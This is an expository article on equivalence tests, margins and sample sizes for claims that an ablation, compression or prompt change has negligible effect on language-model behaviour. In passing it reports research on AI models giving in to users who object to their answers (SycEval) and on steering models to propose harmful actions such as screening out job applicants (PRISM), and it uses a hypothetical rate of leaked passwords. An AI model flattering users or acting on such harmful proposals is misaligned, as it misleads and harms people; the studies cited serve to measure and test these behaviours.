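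The fourth verdict would occur if the average change on 400 prompts had been 0.12 instead of 0.04. The 95% interval would run from 0.032 to 0.208, so the effect would be significantly different from zero but could lie on either side of the margin. If the average change had been 0.30, the whole interval would lie above 0.15, and the researcher could make the stronger claim that the effect is larger than the margin. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls this a minimum effect test. With enough data, a researcher who runs both this test and TOST will almost always get a clear answer, unless the true effect is very close to the margin.

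The same chapter advises against summing up a successful equivalence test as "no effect", or as two groups being "similar", since smaller effects remain possible. It also recommends stating the margin wherever the conclusion appears, including in the abstract. For the example with 400 prompts, an accurate summary would be that replacing the head's output changes the logit difference by less than 0.15 on average on prompts of this kind. "The head is not involved" leaves out the margin, the intervention and the prompts, and readers who would have chosen a margin of 0.05 need to know that this result doesn't meet it. (How to choose the margin is a separate problem, and Schuirmann remarks that it is one for experts in the subject and not for the statistician.)

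### When only one direction matters

Sometimes only one of the two tests is necessary. Suppose an engineer wants to delete the head to make the model smaller and would be happy if the score went up. The engineer needs only a single one-sided test, to reject a fall of 0.15 or more. In medicine this is called a non-inferiority test, and researchers use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

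With 100 prompts, the engineer's test gives $t_L = 2.11$ and a p-value of 0.019. So the same data support "deleting this head does not noticeably hurt the score" but not "this head has a negligible effect on the score". The engineer must choose the one-sided test before seeing the data, because the 5% limit on errors would no longer hold if people could drop whichever of the two tests had failed.

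Most absence claims require testing for effects in both directions. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely in the Mary-and-John task, so ablating one of them can improve the score. Such a head would pass a one-sided test for harm even if its effect were very large. One-sided tests make more sense for scores that can't be negative, such as a measure of how far the model's output moved in any direction. Only a large value would count against the absence claim, so it is enough to show that the average is below some limit.

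### Skewed scores

The calculations above assume that the sample average is roughly normally distributed across repeated samples. With several hundred prompts, this is usually close to true even if the individual changes are not normally distributed. But it can fail when the ablation has a large effect on a few prompts and almost none on the rest.

A common alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. In the example with 400 prompts, the researcher draws 400 of the measured changes at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, then records their average. After repeating this, say, 10,000 times, the researcher takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the averages as a 90% interval. The effect counts as negligible if this interval lies inside the margin. If each prompt was run with several replacement values,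 the researcher should resample whole prompts, because runs on the same prompt tend to give similar results.

These simple bootstrap intervals are often too narrow when the sample is small and very skewed. The bootstrap-t, which recalculates the standard error in every resample, usually does better. Neither method can account for effects that appear only on prompts missing from the sample. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the score by 10 logits on 2% of prompts and does nothing on the rest. The true average effect is a drop of 0.2 logits, which is outside the margin of 0.15. A sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of including none of the affected ones, and the effect would then be exactly zero in every resample. With 400 prompts, the chance is about 0.03%.

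Another option is to test the median change, which a few extreme prompts barely affect. But this tests a different claim. The median change in this example is zero, and it would stay at zero even if the ablation destroyed the behaviour on 40% of prompts.

### Bayesian alternatives

TOST limits how often researchers wrongly declare an effect negligible, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular head's effect is negligible. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different effect sizes were before the experiment. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible those sizes are after the experiment.

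The psychologist John Kruschke advocates a method based on a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which is the range of effects inside the margin. The researcher finds the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Under the decision rule in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values* (2018), the researcher accepts that the effect is practically zero if the whole interval lies inside the region, rejects that claim if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise remains undecided. Lakens points out in his chapter that with a flat prior and intervals of the same width, this method and TOST would give identical results. The main practical advantage of the ROPE method is that it can use reliable earlier evidence.

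A Bayes factor measures how much the data favour one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. If "negligible" and "not negligible" were equally likely before the experiment, a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "negligible" makes the odds 10 to 1. Researchers often treat 3 or 10 as the threshold for a conclusion.

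An interval Bayes factor suits an absence claim because it compares effects inside the margin with effects outside it. Many Bayes factors instead compare an effect of exactly zero with a range of other effects, which is the wrong comparison for such a claim. For the ablation with 10,000 prompts, a Bayes factor of this second kind favours an effect by more than 1,000 to 1 if the alternative is a normal distribution of effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. Yet the effect is almost certainly far smaller than the margin.

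The result still depends on the prior. The next table returns to the ablation with 100 prompts, where TOST was inconclusive, and assumes that the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. (The calculation treats the standard error as known.)

| Standard deviation of the prior | Prior probability that the effect is negligible | Interval Bayes factor for "negligible" | Posterior probability that the effect is negligible |
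|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 68% | 6.3 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 79 | 87% |

Widening the prior makes the Bayes factor more than 12 times as large with the same data. Under the wide prior, most of the probability for "not negligible" is on effects of a logit or more. An observed change of 0.04 would be very surprising if the true effect were that large, so the data seem to favour "negligible" strongly. This is a version of Lindley's paradox, in which someone can get strong support for a null hypothesis by making the alternative vague enough.

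The posterior probability changes much less, from 93% to 87%. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, explain that a wide prior increases the Bayes factor for "negligible" but also makes "negligible" much less probable to begin with, and these two changes partly cancel out. For the same reason, the region of practical equivalence looks less sensitive to the prior than Bayes factors do. In this example, the result is "undecided" under both priors. Liao and colleagues also recommend reporting the posterior probability itself, because "undecided" could mean that the effect is very probably negligible or that there is an even chance either way.

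### Do Bayes factors need less data?

Statisticians disagree about which method to recommend. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde and colleagues compared several methods and found that TOST and the region of practical equivalence rarely established equivalence in small samples. They recommended interval Bayes factors, which established it more often.

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factors had done better only because they were less strict. They repeated the simulations after adjusting each method so that, when the true effect was exactly as large as the margin, it wrongly declared equivalence 5% of the time. The Bayesian methods then performed almost identically to each other and to a frequentist test that is slightly more powerful than TOST. TOST still did worse when samples and margins were small. To get the 5% error rate,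 they had to use Bayes factor thresholds from 4.0 to 196.2, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior.

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues replied in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods in practice. Researchers do normally use a fixed threshold, such as 3 or 10, and don't adjust it for each experiment. But this is a reason for caution about Bayes factors, because Linde and colleagues had found that interval Bayes factors wrongly declared equivalence more often than the other methods at their usual thresholds. In interpretability, this error means dismissing a component that matters. Researchers who want to support an absence claim with a Bayes factor should therefore simulate how often their threshold would lead to this error, and show how the result changes under other reasonable priors.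 The same applies to one-sided claims, for which van Ravenzwaaij, Monden and colleagues (2019) provide Bayes factors in *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs*.

A more radical proposal is to use no fixed threshold. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so it should depend on how harmful each possible mistake would be as well as on the evidence. In the simple trial that Lindley analyses, this approach gives a seriously different result from the usual significance tests. But it requires quantifying those harms, which is difficult for a general scientific claim about what a component does.

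### Both methods in one study

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* used both TOST and Bayes factors to audit SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in when a scripted user objects to its answer. The researchers suspected that details of the script affected the results. Their policy was never to report that a detail made no difference based on a non-significant result alone.

Moving a request for a concise answer from the objection to the original question made Llama-3.1-8B agree with the user 5.1 percentage points less often. For Qwen3-4B, the 0.7-point rise mentioned earlier had a TOST p-value of 0.0415 against the researchers' preset margin of 4.5 points. The Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect.

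These two numbers agree, but one makes the result look closer than the other does. If the researchers used the ordinary form of TOST, a p-value of 0.0415 implies a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 90% interval from roughly −2.9 to 4.3. The effect therefore passed narrowly and would have failed with a margin of 4 points. The result also applies to only one version of the script. When the objection also named a specific answer, moving the request lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of agreement by 4.8 points. That change was not significant (p = 0.26), but it was larger than the margin, so there is no evidence that the request's position has a negligible effect in that version.

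The other detail was whether the objection named an answer. The script has four levels of objection. At the two weakest, the user normally just disagrees, and adding a named answer made Llama-3.1-8B agree with the user more often, by 49.5 and 47.5 percentage points. The two strongest levels already name an answer, so the researchers expected naming it again to have no effect.

| Level of objection | Questions | Change in agreement | Bound | Bayes factor for no effect |
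|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a made-up justification | 39 | +5.9 points | ±11.4 points | 2.64 |
| Also includes a fake citation | 28 | +4.3 points | ±9.0 points | 3.95 |

The study describes the first Bayes factor as inconclusive and the second as favouring no effect. The second, 3.95, passes the common threshold of 3 but would raise even odds to only about 80%. The equivalence bound of 9.0 points is twice the margin in the Qwen3-4B test. These results are good evidence that naming an answer has a much smaller effect at the strongest levels than at the weakest, where the effect is nearly 50 points, and the researchers' argument rests mainly on this difference. The results are too imprecise to show that naming the answer again has no effect.

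## How small must an effect be to count as negligible?

Any effect will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough, so a claim that an effect is negligible is only as well justified as the margin. In the earlier example, ablating a head on 100 prompts gave a 90% interval from −0.109 to 0.189 logits. This was inconclusive with a margin of 0.15, but a researcher who had chosen 0.2 would have reported a negligible effect. The data from 400 prompts passed at 0.15 but would have failed at 0.1.

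Setting no margin is worse. Lakens argues in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that a prediction of "some effect", with no minimum size, is practically unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always reply that the effect is slightly too small for the last study to have detected. Someone who insists that a head is involved in a task can make the same reply to any finite experiment.

### One dataset, three margins

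A recent study of mixture-of-experts models shows how much can depend on the choice. These models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained five variants that differed mainly in how they routed tokens through the experts. They then compared every pair on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

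| Margin (difference in loss) | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 |

Their main conclusion, that the five variants are equivalent, uses the margin of 0.03. They justify this margin by noting that two training runs of the same variant with different random seeds differed by 0.013, and that a standard router with about five times as many routing parameters beat the best variant by 0.033, which they treat as a real difference. These figures make 0.03 plausible, but they don't favour it over 0.02.

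Ternovtsii and Bilak do not say whether they fixed the margin before seeing the results. This matters because the 90% interval for the two variants furthest apart runs from −0.030 to −0.017, which makes 0.03 almost exactly the narrowest margin at which all ten pairs pass. The interval for the standard router's advantage over the best variant, 0.025 to 0.041, lies partly inside the margin, so by their own criterion the data don't establish that this advantage is more than negligible.

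### Working back from a decision

The best reason for a margin is that a smaller effect would not change what anyone does. Lakens's chapter describes a study of whether women's faces become redder during the fertile phase of their cycle. The theory was that the redness is a signal to men, so an increase matters only if men can see it. The researchers found an increase in 22 women, but it was too small for men to see, which counts against the theory.

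Medical researchers sometimes base the threshold on patients' own judgments. They measure symptoms before and after treatment, ask each patient whether they feel better, and look at how much the scores changed among those who say yes. According to the same chapter, one such study of a common depression questionnaire found that the smallest important improvement was a 17.5% reduction from the patient's starting score.

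For a language model, this approach means translating the score into behaviour. In the Mary-and-John task, lowering the average logit difference of 3.56 by 0.15 reduces the probability of "Mary", considering only the two names, from 97.2% to 96.8%. If the model had been undecided between the names, the same fall would have reduced the probability from 50% to 46.3%. A margin of 0.15 logits therefore allows a change of 0.4 percentage points on one prompt and 3.7 on another. (If the model always outputs its top-scoring token, the fall changes the answer only on prompts where "Mary" led by less than 0.15.)

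The decision also has to depend on the score being tested. When Ternovtsii and Bilak compared three of their variants on three question-answering benchmarks, with a margin of two percentage points of accuracy, only one of nine comparisons passed. The variant with the best loss scored worst on two of the benchmarks. All of these small models scored close to chance, so the benchmarks are weak evidence about which variant is better. But someone choosing a model to answer questions could not rely on the equivalence in loss.

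The main weakness of this approach is that different people face different decisions. An engineer who wants to delete a head to save memory might accept a loss of accuracy that would alarm an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism. In basic research there may be no decision to base the margin on, so researchers need another way to set it.

### A share of a known effect

Alternatively, one can measure the effect of a mechanism known to be present and count anything below a stated share of that effect as negligible. Drug regulators have used this reasoning for decades. When a company tests a new drug against a standard one, giving some patients a placebo is often unethical. The company must therefore prove indirectly that the new drug works, by showing that the drug keeps enough of the standard one's benefit.

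The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials sets the margin in two steps. M1 is the whole effect the standard drug can reliably be expected to have in the new trial. Researchers usually estimate it from earlier placebo-controlled trials and take the cautious end of the confidence interval. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and it can't be larger than M1. In trials of treatments for heart disease, M2 is often half of M1.

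Suppose that earlier trials found that the standard drug prevents six deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% interval from four to eight. M1 is then four, the lower end of the interval. To preserve half of it, the company must show that the new drug causes fewer than two extra deaths per 100 patients compared with the standard drug. With a margin of five, a new drug that was worse than a placebo could pass if the standard drug actually prevents four deaths per 100 patients.

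The same calculation works for an ablation. If ablating a head that is known to matter lowers the score by 1.2 logits, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.6, a researcher who wants to exclude effects a tenth as large should use a margin of 0.08 logits, which is a tenth of the interval's lower end. The comparison is safest when the known mechanism is in the same model and the researcher measures it on the same prompts. Drug researchers face a similar problem, because the standard drug may work less well in the new trial than it did in the old ones.

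A margin set as a share of a known mechanism's effect is easy to understand, but it can be too wide if that mechanism is unusually strong, because a tenth of a very large effect can still be large. This is particularly likely with mechanisms that researchers planted themselves, since they may have trained the mechanisms to be easy to find. A 10% margin for each component also doesn't limit the combined effect of many components.

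A margin can also be too wide for the effect under study, as it was in *PRISM*, a study of tool use by language models. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) changed how often models proposed harmful actions, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. They estimated the direction once from the model's own responses and once from those of a compressed copy, then tested whether the two versions had equivalent effects, within a margin of 7 percentage points.

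In one model, Ministral-3-8B, subtracting the first direction reduced harmful proposals by only 6.0 points. If subtracting the second direction had done nothing, the two effects would have differed by 6.0 points, which is inside the margin. The measured interval for the difference was much narrower than the margin, running from −1.1 to 1.1 points, so the two effects differed by no more than about a fifth of the first direction's effect.

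The same test applies to the mixture-of-experts study, whose margin of 0.03 is about 90% of the 0.033 advantage it treats as real. The published intervals imply that only four of the ten pairs would pass if the margin were half that advantage.

### A share of the natural input change

Researchers can also compare an ablation's effect with the effect of changing the input. In the Mary-and-John task, swapping the names so that Mary gives the drink reverses the correct answer, so the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" should go from about 3.56 to about −3.56, a change of about 7.1. That change is a natural benchmark for a claim that some pathway does not carry the names, because it shows how much the output moves when everything that depends on the names changes at once. Researchers can also use it without having already found a mechanism.

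The share still needs a justification. A tenth of 7.1 is 0.71 logits, and a fall of that size would roughly halve the odds in favour of "Mary", from 35:1 to 17:1. It is hard to say that a component with such an effect plays no part, so "less than 10% of the total effect" can sound stricter than it is.

Setting the margin at a tenth of the total effect is least useful when that total is small. The input change might act through two pathways that push the output in opposite directions and nearly cancel, which would make the margin tiny even though each pathway could have a large effect. If a hint raised the rate of some answer by only one percentage point, for example, the margin would be 0.1 points, and few experiments could measure an effect that precisely.

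### The spread of random interventions

Another common idea is to ablate random components, or push activations in random directions, and call an effect negligible if it is no larger than the effects these interventions usually have. Random interventions are easy to run and show how much an untargeted disturbance typically changes the score, but that change may itself be large enough to matter.

Bonás and colleagues tried three random directions in each model, at the same layer and strength as their fitted direction. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful proposals when the models had instructions to refuse unethical requests.

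| Model | Rate without intervention | Change with the fitted direction | Change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | +76.5 points | 0 to +0.1 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2.9% | +6.3 points | −0.1 to +0.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +19.7 points | −15.2 to −10.3 points |

A margin taken from these controls would be close to zero for Qwen and about 15 points for Llama. Few people would call a 15-point change in the rate of harmful actions negligible. The random directions did impair Qwen, reducing its accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks by 11 to 19 points. Its harmful rate barely moved partly because it was already at zero. Three directions are also too few to estimate a spread, and Bonás and colleagues caution against treating them as a full null distribution.

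Random interventions are more useful as a check on the experiment. If an untargeted change of the same size moves the score by 15 points, the researcher can't attribute a 5-point change to the specific content of a component. The researcher should look for a gentler intervention before using a margin of 5. Social scientists have a related problem with correlations, because many things about people are loosely connected. Lakens's chapter mentions a proposal to test correlations against 0.1 instead of zero, since smaller ones are common and often mean little for the theory. That rule is meant to stop researchers from making too much of a small effect. It doesn't show that every effect below 0.1 is harmless.

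Margins based on measurement error have the same limitation. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes, small models that read information from a network's activations, to predict a language model's errors beyond what its own confidence reveals. Carmichael then tested whether a nonlinear probe did better than a linear one. The score was a correlation, and the margin was 0.03, twice the largest change in score (0.015) when the probe used another of the three best layers.

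At this margin, the two kinds of probe were equivalent on average across ten models, but both used the same training settings. When Carmichael tuned its settings, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.014 to 0.067, and by more than 0.03 in 8 of 11 comparisons. The equivalence therefore doesn't extend to nonlinear probes in general.

A decision-based margin would have made these gains easier to interpret. A main claim of the study is that some models lack a readable signal, scoring around 0.1, while the healthy models in its controlled comparison score at least 0.21. To challenge this claim, a better probe would have to raise the score of a model without the signal to at least 0.21. None did, and the highest score a nonlinear probe reached on such a model was 0.172. Gains of 0.04 matter to someone trying to build the best probe, but they don't overturn the claim about the models.

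### Standardised effect sizes

Researchers who don't know what a change in their score means often turn to standardised effect sizes. The best known is Cohen's *d*, which in an ablation experiment is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Psychologists conventionally call a value of 0.2 small, but that convention doesn't justify using 0.2 as the margin for everything.

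A margin set in standard deviations gets wider as the measurements get noisier. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.9 logits, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.18 logits. Suppose another researcher ablates the same head but uses a noisier set of replacement values, which raises the standard deviation to 2.7 logits and the margin to 0.54. An effect of 0.4 logits, clearly too large under the first margin, now counts as negligible even though the head is just as important. The second researcher could tighten the margin again just by averaging several replacements for each prompt.

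The same raw difference is larger in standard deviations when scores bunch together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what happens when developers replace a language model that grades research proposals with a newer version. One new version, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave almost every proposal the same score. Across a set of 48 test proposals, the standard deviation was 0.94 points for the old version and 0.31 for the new one. A half-point shift is therefore about 0.5 standard deviations using the old version's scores and 1.6 using the new version's.

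Lakens's chapter gives another reason to state margins in raw units. Converting a standardised margin into logits requires the sample's standard deviation, which is uncertain, and this biases the result slightly. Standardised margins let people run equivalence tests when they have no idea how variable their scores will be, but interpretability researchers can usually find out with a small pilot experiment.

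### Margins that come from the data

Every dataset has a narrowest margin at which it would pass. Since the whole 90% interval has to fit inside the margin, this is the distance from zero to the end of the interval that lies further away:

$$m^{*} = |\bar{d}| + c\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

In the running example, $m^{*}$ is 0.189 logits with 100 prompts, 0.114 with 400 and 0.055 with 10,000. Reporting $m^{*}$ is useful because the magnitude of the true effect exceeds it in at most 5% of repeated experiments. The researcher can therefore say that the data exclude effects of that size or larger.

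Passing an equivalence test with margin $m^{*}$ does not show that the effect is negligible, because every experiment passes at its own $m^{*}$, even one with five prompts. Passing is informative when the margin was chosen in advance, because the test could then have failed.

Zhang and Yang registered their tests in advance without specifying the smallest effect that would matter, so they reported the narrowest margins their data allowed. They call these margins "exclusion bounds" and state that the bounds are not declarations of equivalence.

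One question was whether the old and new graders would agree more if both received the same list of facts about each proposal. The facts narrowed the gap between the two graders by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded a reduction of 0.143 or more. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, so the facts could account for up to about half of it. The data support the conclusion that the facts don't close the gap, but not that they make no difference.

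Zhang and Yang tested on 33 proposals whether a benefit from giving graders a list of defects would reappear in the Mistral models. The estimate was close to zero, at −0.082 standard deviations, but the exclusion bound was 0.427, which is larger than most of the effects in the study. They call the result "null" in the main text, but correctly explain in an appendix that readers should treat it as inconclusive.

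The 7-point margin used by Bonás and colleagues falls between these two cases. A reviewer suggested it after the main results were known, but it wasn't calculated from the data. The researchers label the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had established that 7 points is negligible in practice. All five comparisons passed, using intervals widened to account for making five claims. The interval that extended furthest reached 5.5 points, so reporting that the data excluded effects larger than 5.5 points would have been more informative than reporting a pass at 7.

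Exclusion bounds let readers apply their own margins. A reader who already believed that only effects above 0.2 logits matter can accept the result from 100 prompts, while one who cares about effects of 0.1 can reject it. The most informative report therefore gives the margin, the reason for it, when the researchers chose it, and the exclusion bound. It should also state how often the effect might recur. Zhang and Yang note that their bounds apply to a single round of testing, and that effects too small to detect could build up if a pipeline goes through many rounds.

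### Rare harms and large numbers of uses

Margins that look strict on a benchmark can be far too loose for safety claims. Suppose a component raises the rate at which a model leaks users' passwords by 0.1 percentage points. Most researchers would see no difference worth reporting on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, where this is one extra leak, but it adds up to 1,000 extra leaks in a million uses.

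It is better to start from the number of acts that would be unacceptable. If a developer expects $N$ uses and would change course over $A$ extra acts, the margin for the rate is

$$m = \frac{A}{N}.$$

If we can accept at most ten leaked passwords in a million uses, the margin is 0.001 percentage points, whereas accepting up to 10,000 slightly rude replies in a million gives a margin of one percentage point. The margin for the same model and benchmark can therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on how bad the act is.

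The calculation has to count only uses that resemble the benchmark. Benchmarks of harmful behaviour often consist entirely of requests that invite it, while most real users ask for nothing of the sort. If one use in 10,000 resembles the benchmark, a million uses include 100 such requests, and an increase of 0.1 percentage points would lead to one extra harmful act in every ten million uses. At the same proportion, a margin of 7 points would allow seven extra acts in a million uses, compared with 70,000 if every use were like the benchmark. Developers who don't know the proportion can't tell whether a margin on the benchmark is strict enough, and that proportion can change quickly if people discover a way to exploit the model.

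Even with the right proportion, the margin may be too narrow for any feasible experiment to test. If the true rate of an act is 0.1%, 1,000 prompts have a 37% chance of producing no cases. When the margin is too narrow to test, the developer should report the exclusion bound and the number of acts it would allow, rather than widen the margin until the test passes.

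## How much data does an absence claim need?

Once researchers have chosen a margin, they can calculate how many prompts the equivalence test needs before running it. In the attention-head example, the margin was 0.15 logits and the effect had a standard deviation of 0.9 across prompts. Even if the head's true average effect were exactly zero, researchers using TOST would conclude that it was negligible only about 2% of the time with 100 prompts, but about 91% of the time with 400.

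### The sample size formula

These percentages are the power of the equivalence test. To see where they come from, suppose that the true average effect is zero and the prompts are independent, so the standard error is $\mathrm{SE} = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Let $z_q$ be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$, so $z_{0.95}$ is 1.645. If each one-sided test has an error rate of $\alpha$, TOST succeeds when the sample average is within $m - z_{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{SE}$ of zero. Dividing by the standard error gives

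$$\text{power} = P\!\left(|Z| \le \frac{m}{\mathrm{SE}} - z_{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For a power of $1-\beta$, the average must fall outside this range with probability $\beta$. It can do so by being too high or too low. These are equally likely when the true effect is zero, so each has probability $\beta/2$. The right-hand side of the inequality must therefore equal $z_{1-\beta/2}$, which gives

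$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2.$$

For 80% power, $\beta/2$ is 0.1 and $z_{0.9}$ is 1.282, so the example needs $(2.926 \times 0.9/0.15)^2$, or 309 prompts after rounding up. For 90% power, it needs 390.

An ordinary significance test would need 283 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15. As Lakens notes, equivalence tests need only slightly more data than ordinary tests. Absence claims need a lot of data mainly because the margin is often much smaller than the effects researchers usually try to detect.

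The formula also includes the standard deviation, which usually comes from a pilot experiment. If 20 pilot prompts gave a standard deviation of 0.9, a 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 0.68 to 1.31, assuming normally distributed effects. The required number of prompts could then be anywhere from about 180 to 660, so planning for more prompts than the pilot suggests is sensible.

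### Narrow margins and non-zero effects

Because the margin is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of prompts. A margin of 0.075 logits needs 1,234 prompts, and a margin of 0.015 needs 30,830.

The number also rises if the true effect is not zero. If the true effect is $\delta$, the sample average is more likely to end up too close to one end of the margin than the other, and the distance to the nearer end is only $m - |\delta|$. Unless $\delta$ is very small, nearly all of the risk is on that side, so $\beta$ no longer needs to be split:

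$$n \approx \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{m - |\delta|}\right)^2.$$

| True effect (logits) | Prompts for 80% power with a margin of 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 309 |
| 0.05 | about 500 |
| 0.10 | about 2,000 |
| 0.14 | about 50,000 |
| 0.15 | No number is enough |

When the true effect equals the margin, the test should succeed at most 5% of the time, however much data there is.

In *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, Shieh (2016) adapts both versions of the formula to two separate groups and uses them as starting points for an exact calculation. The exact calculation is important for effects close to zero. For a true effect of 0.001 logits, the second version gives a sample size of 226 prompts, but the test needs about 309. In one of Shieh's examples, with a margin of 0.2231 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the test needs 15 observations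 per group if the true difference is zero and 34 if it is 0.1, which is less than half the margin.

Few components are likely to have an average effect of exactly zero. A researcher who expects an effect of up to 0.05 logits should therefore plan for about 500 prompts, because with 309 the test would have only about a 61% chance of showing equivalence if the effect were 0.05.

### Power calculated from the observed effect

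After a non-significant result, some researchers judge whether the experiment was large enough by calculating its power as if the observed effect were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of power calculations to interpret finished experiments "fundamentally flawed".

Power calculated this way adds no information because the p-value already determines it. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* gives the example of a p-value of 0.05, which always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. A larger p-value means lower observed power. In the ablation example, the p-values of 0.66 and 0.37 correspond to observed powers of about 7% and 14%. Treating high observed power as support for absence would also get the evidence backwards, since the non-significant results with the highest observed power have the smallest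 p-values.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculated after an experiment can be valid, which is true if the calculation doesn't use the observed effect. The 2% figure for 100 prompts depends only on the margin, the standard deviation and the number of prompts, and it shows that the experiment had almost no chance of supporting the absence claim. But power describes the experiment's design, so the confidence interval is still needed to show which effects the data rule out.

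### An audit of compressed models

Developers often compress language models, for example by storing their weights with fewer bits, and then report that performance is practically unchanged. Like an absence claim about a component, this is a claim that altering the model has a negligible effect on a score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an audit Amogh Singh published in August 2026, calculates how much data such claims need.

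Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each covering one compressed model, its original and one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. Because both models in a comparison answered the same questions, Singh could see which answers had changed.

If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the difference between the two models' scores on a question is −1, 0 or 1. When their overall accuracy is the same, the variance of this difference is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, which Singh calls churn. The standard deviation is the square root of churn. If the models had answered separate random samples of questions, the standard deviation would be $\sqrt{2p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is their accuracy. That value is usually much larger than the square root of churn, because two versions of a model tend to get the same questions right.

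The table shows how many questions each benchmark needs for a margin of two percentage points if churn is at its median level. The fourth column corrects an error in the published figures; the error is explained below. The last column shows how many times more questions the test would need if the two models answered separate samples.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Published requirement | Corrected, to the nearest ten | Saving from pairing |
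|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 14.7× |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 9.7× |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 4.4% | 681 | 940 | 9.5× |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 5.3% | 827 | 1,140 | 9.3× |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 4.5% | 695 | 960 | 7.1× |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.9% | 1,218 | 1,690 | 6.0× |
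| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 5.2% | 800 | 1,110 | 5.3× |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,960 | 4.0× |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 3.6× |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.1% | 2,186 | 3,030 | 2.4× |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2.3× |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 4.2× |

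The number of questions needed depends on churn, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions. (The rows for MMLU-Pro and IFEval are based on only five and eight comparisons, respectively.) The same calculation applies to an ablation scored by accuracy, where churn is the share of prompts on which the ablation changes whether the answer is right.

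A compressed model can have the same accuracy as the original and still behave differently on individual questions. Across all the comparisons, median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones.

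About 71% of the public comparisons were too small to show either a difference from zero or equivalence within two points.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model achieved. None of the sources released individual answers for the tasks behind its claim, so readers could not run a paired test. For five claims, too little suitable information was available for Singh to calculate how many questions were needed. Ten of the other 11 used enough questions for a margin of two points. The exception was the paper introducing the popular compression method GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010 by Singh's calculation.

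### A correction to the audit's figures

Singh's formula assumes a true difference of zero but uses $z_{1-\beta}$, which is 0.842, instead of $z_{1-\beta/2}$, which is 1.282. It therefore allows a 20% chance that the average will be too high and another 20% chance that it will be too low, so the power is 60% rather than the stated 80%. Shieh and Lakens both use $\beta/2$ for this case.

In the appendix, Singh correctly explains why the first term should be the one-sided $z_{1-\alpha}$, but gives no reason for using $\beta$ instead of $\beta/2$ in the second. Singh's software originally used 1.96 for the first term, and Singh replaced it with 1.645 because the larger value would have inflated every requirement by about 27%. The inflated figures would have been closer to correct, with a power of about 75%.

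Correcting the formula raises every sample size requirement by about 39%. For MMLU, the requirement rises from 2,164 questions to 2,998. The correction matters most for small benchmarks. The full GSM8K test, for example, has 1,319 questions, which is more than the published requirement of 1,184 but less than the corrected one of about 1,640.

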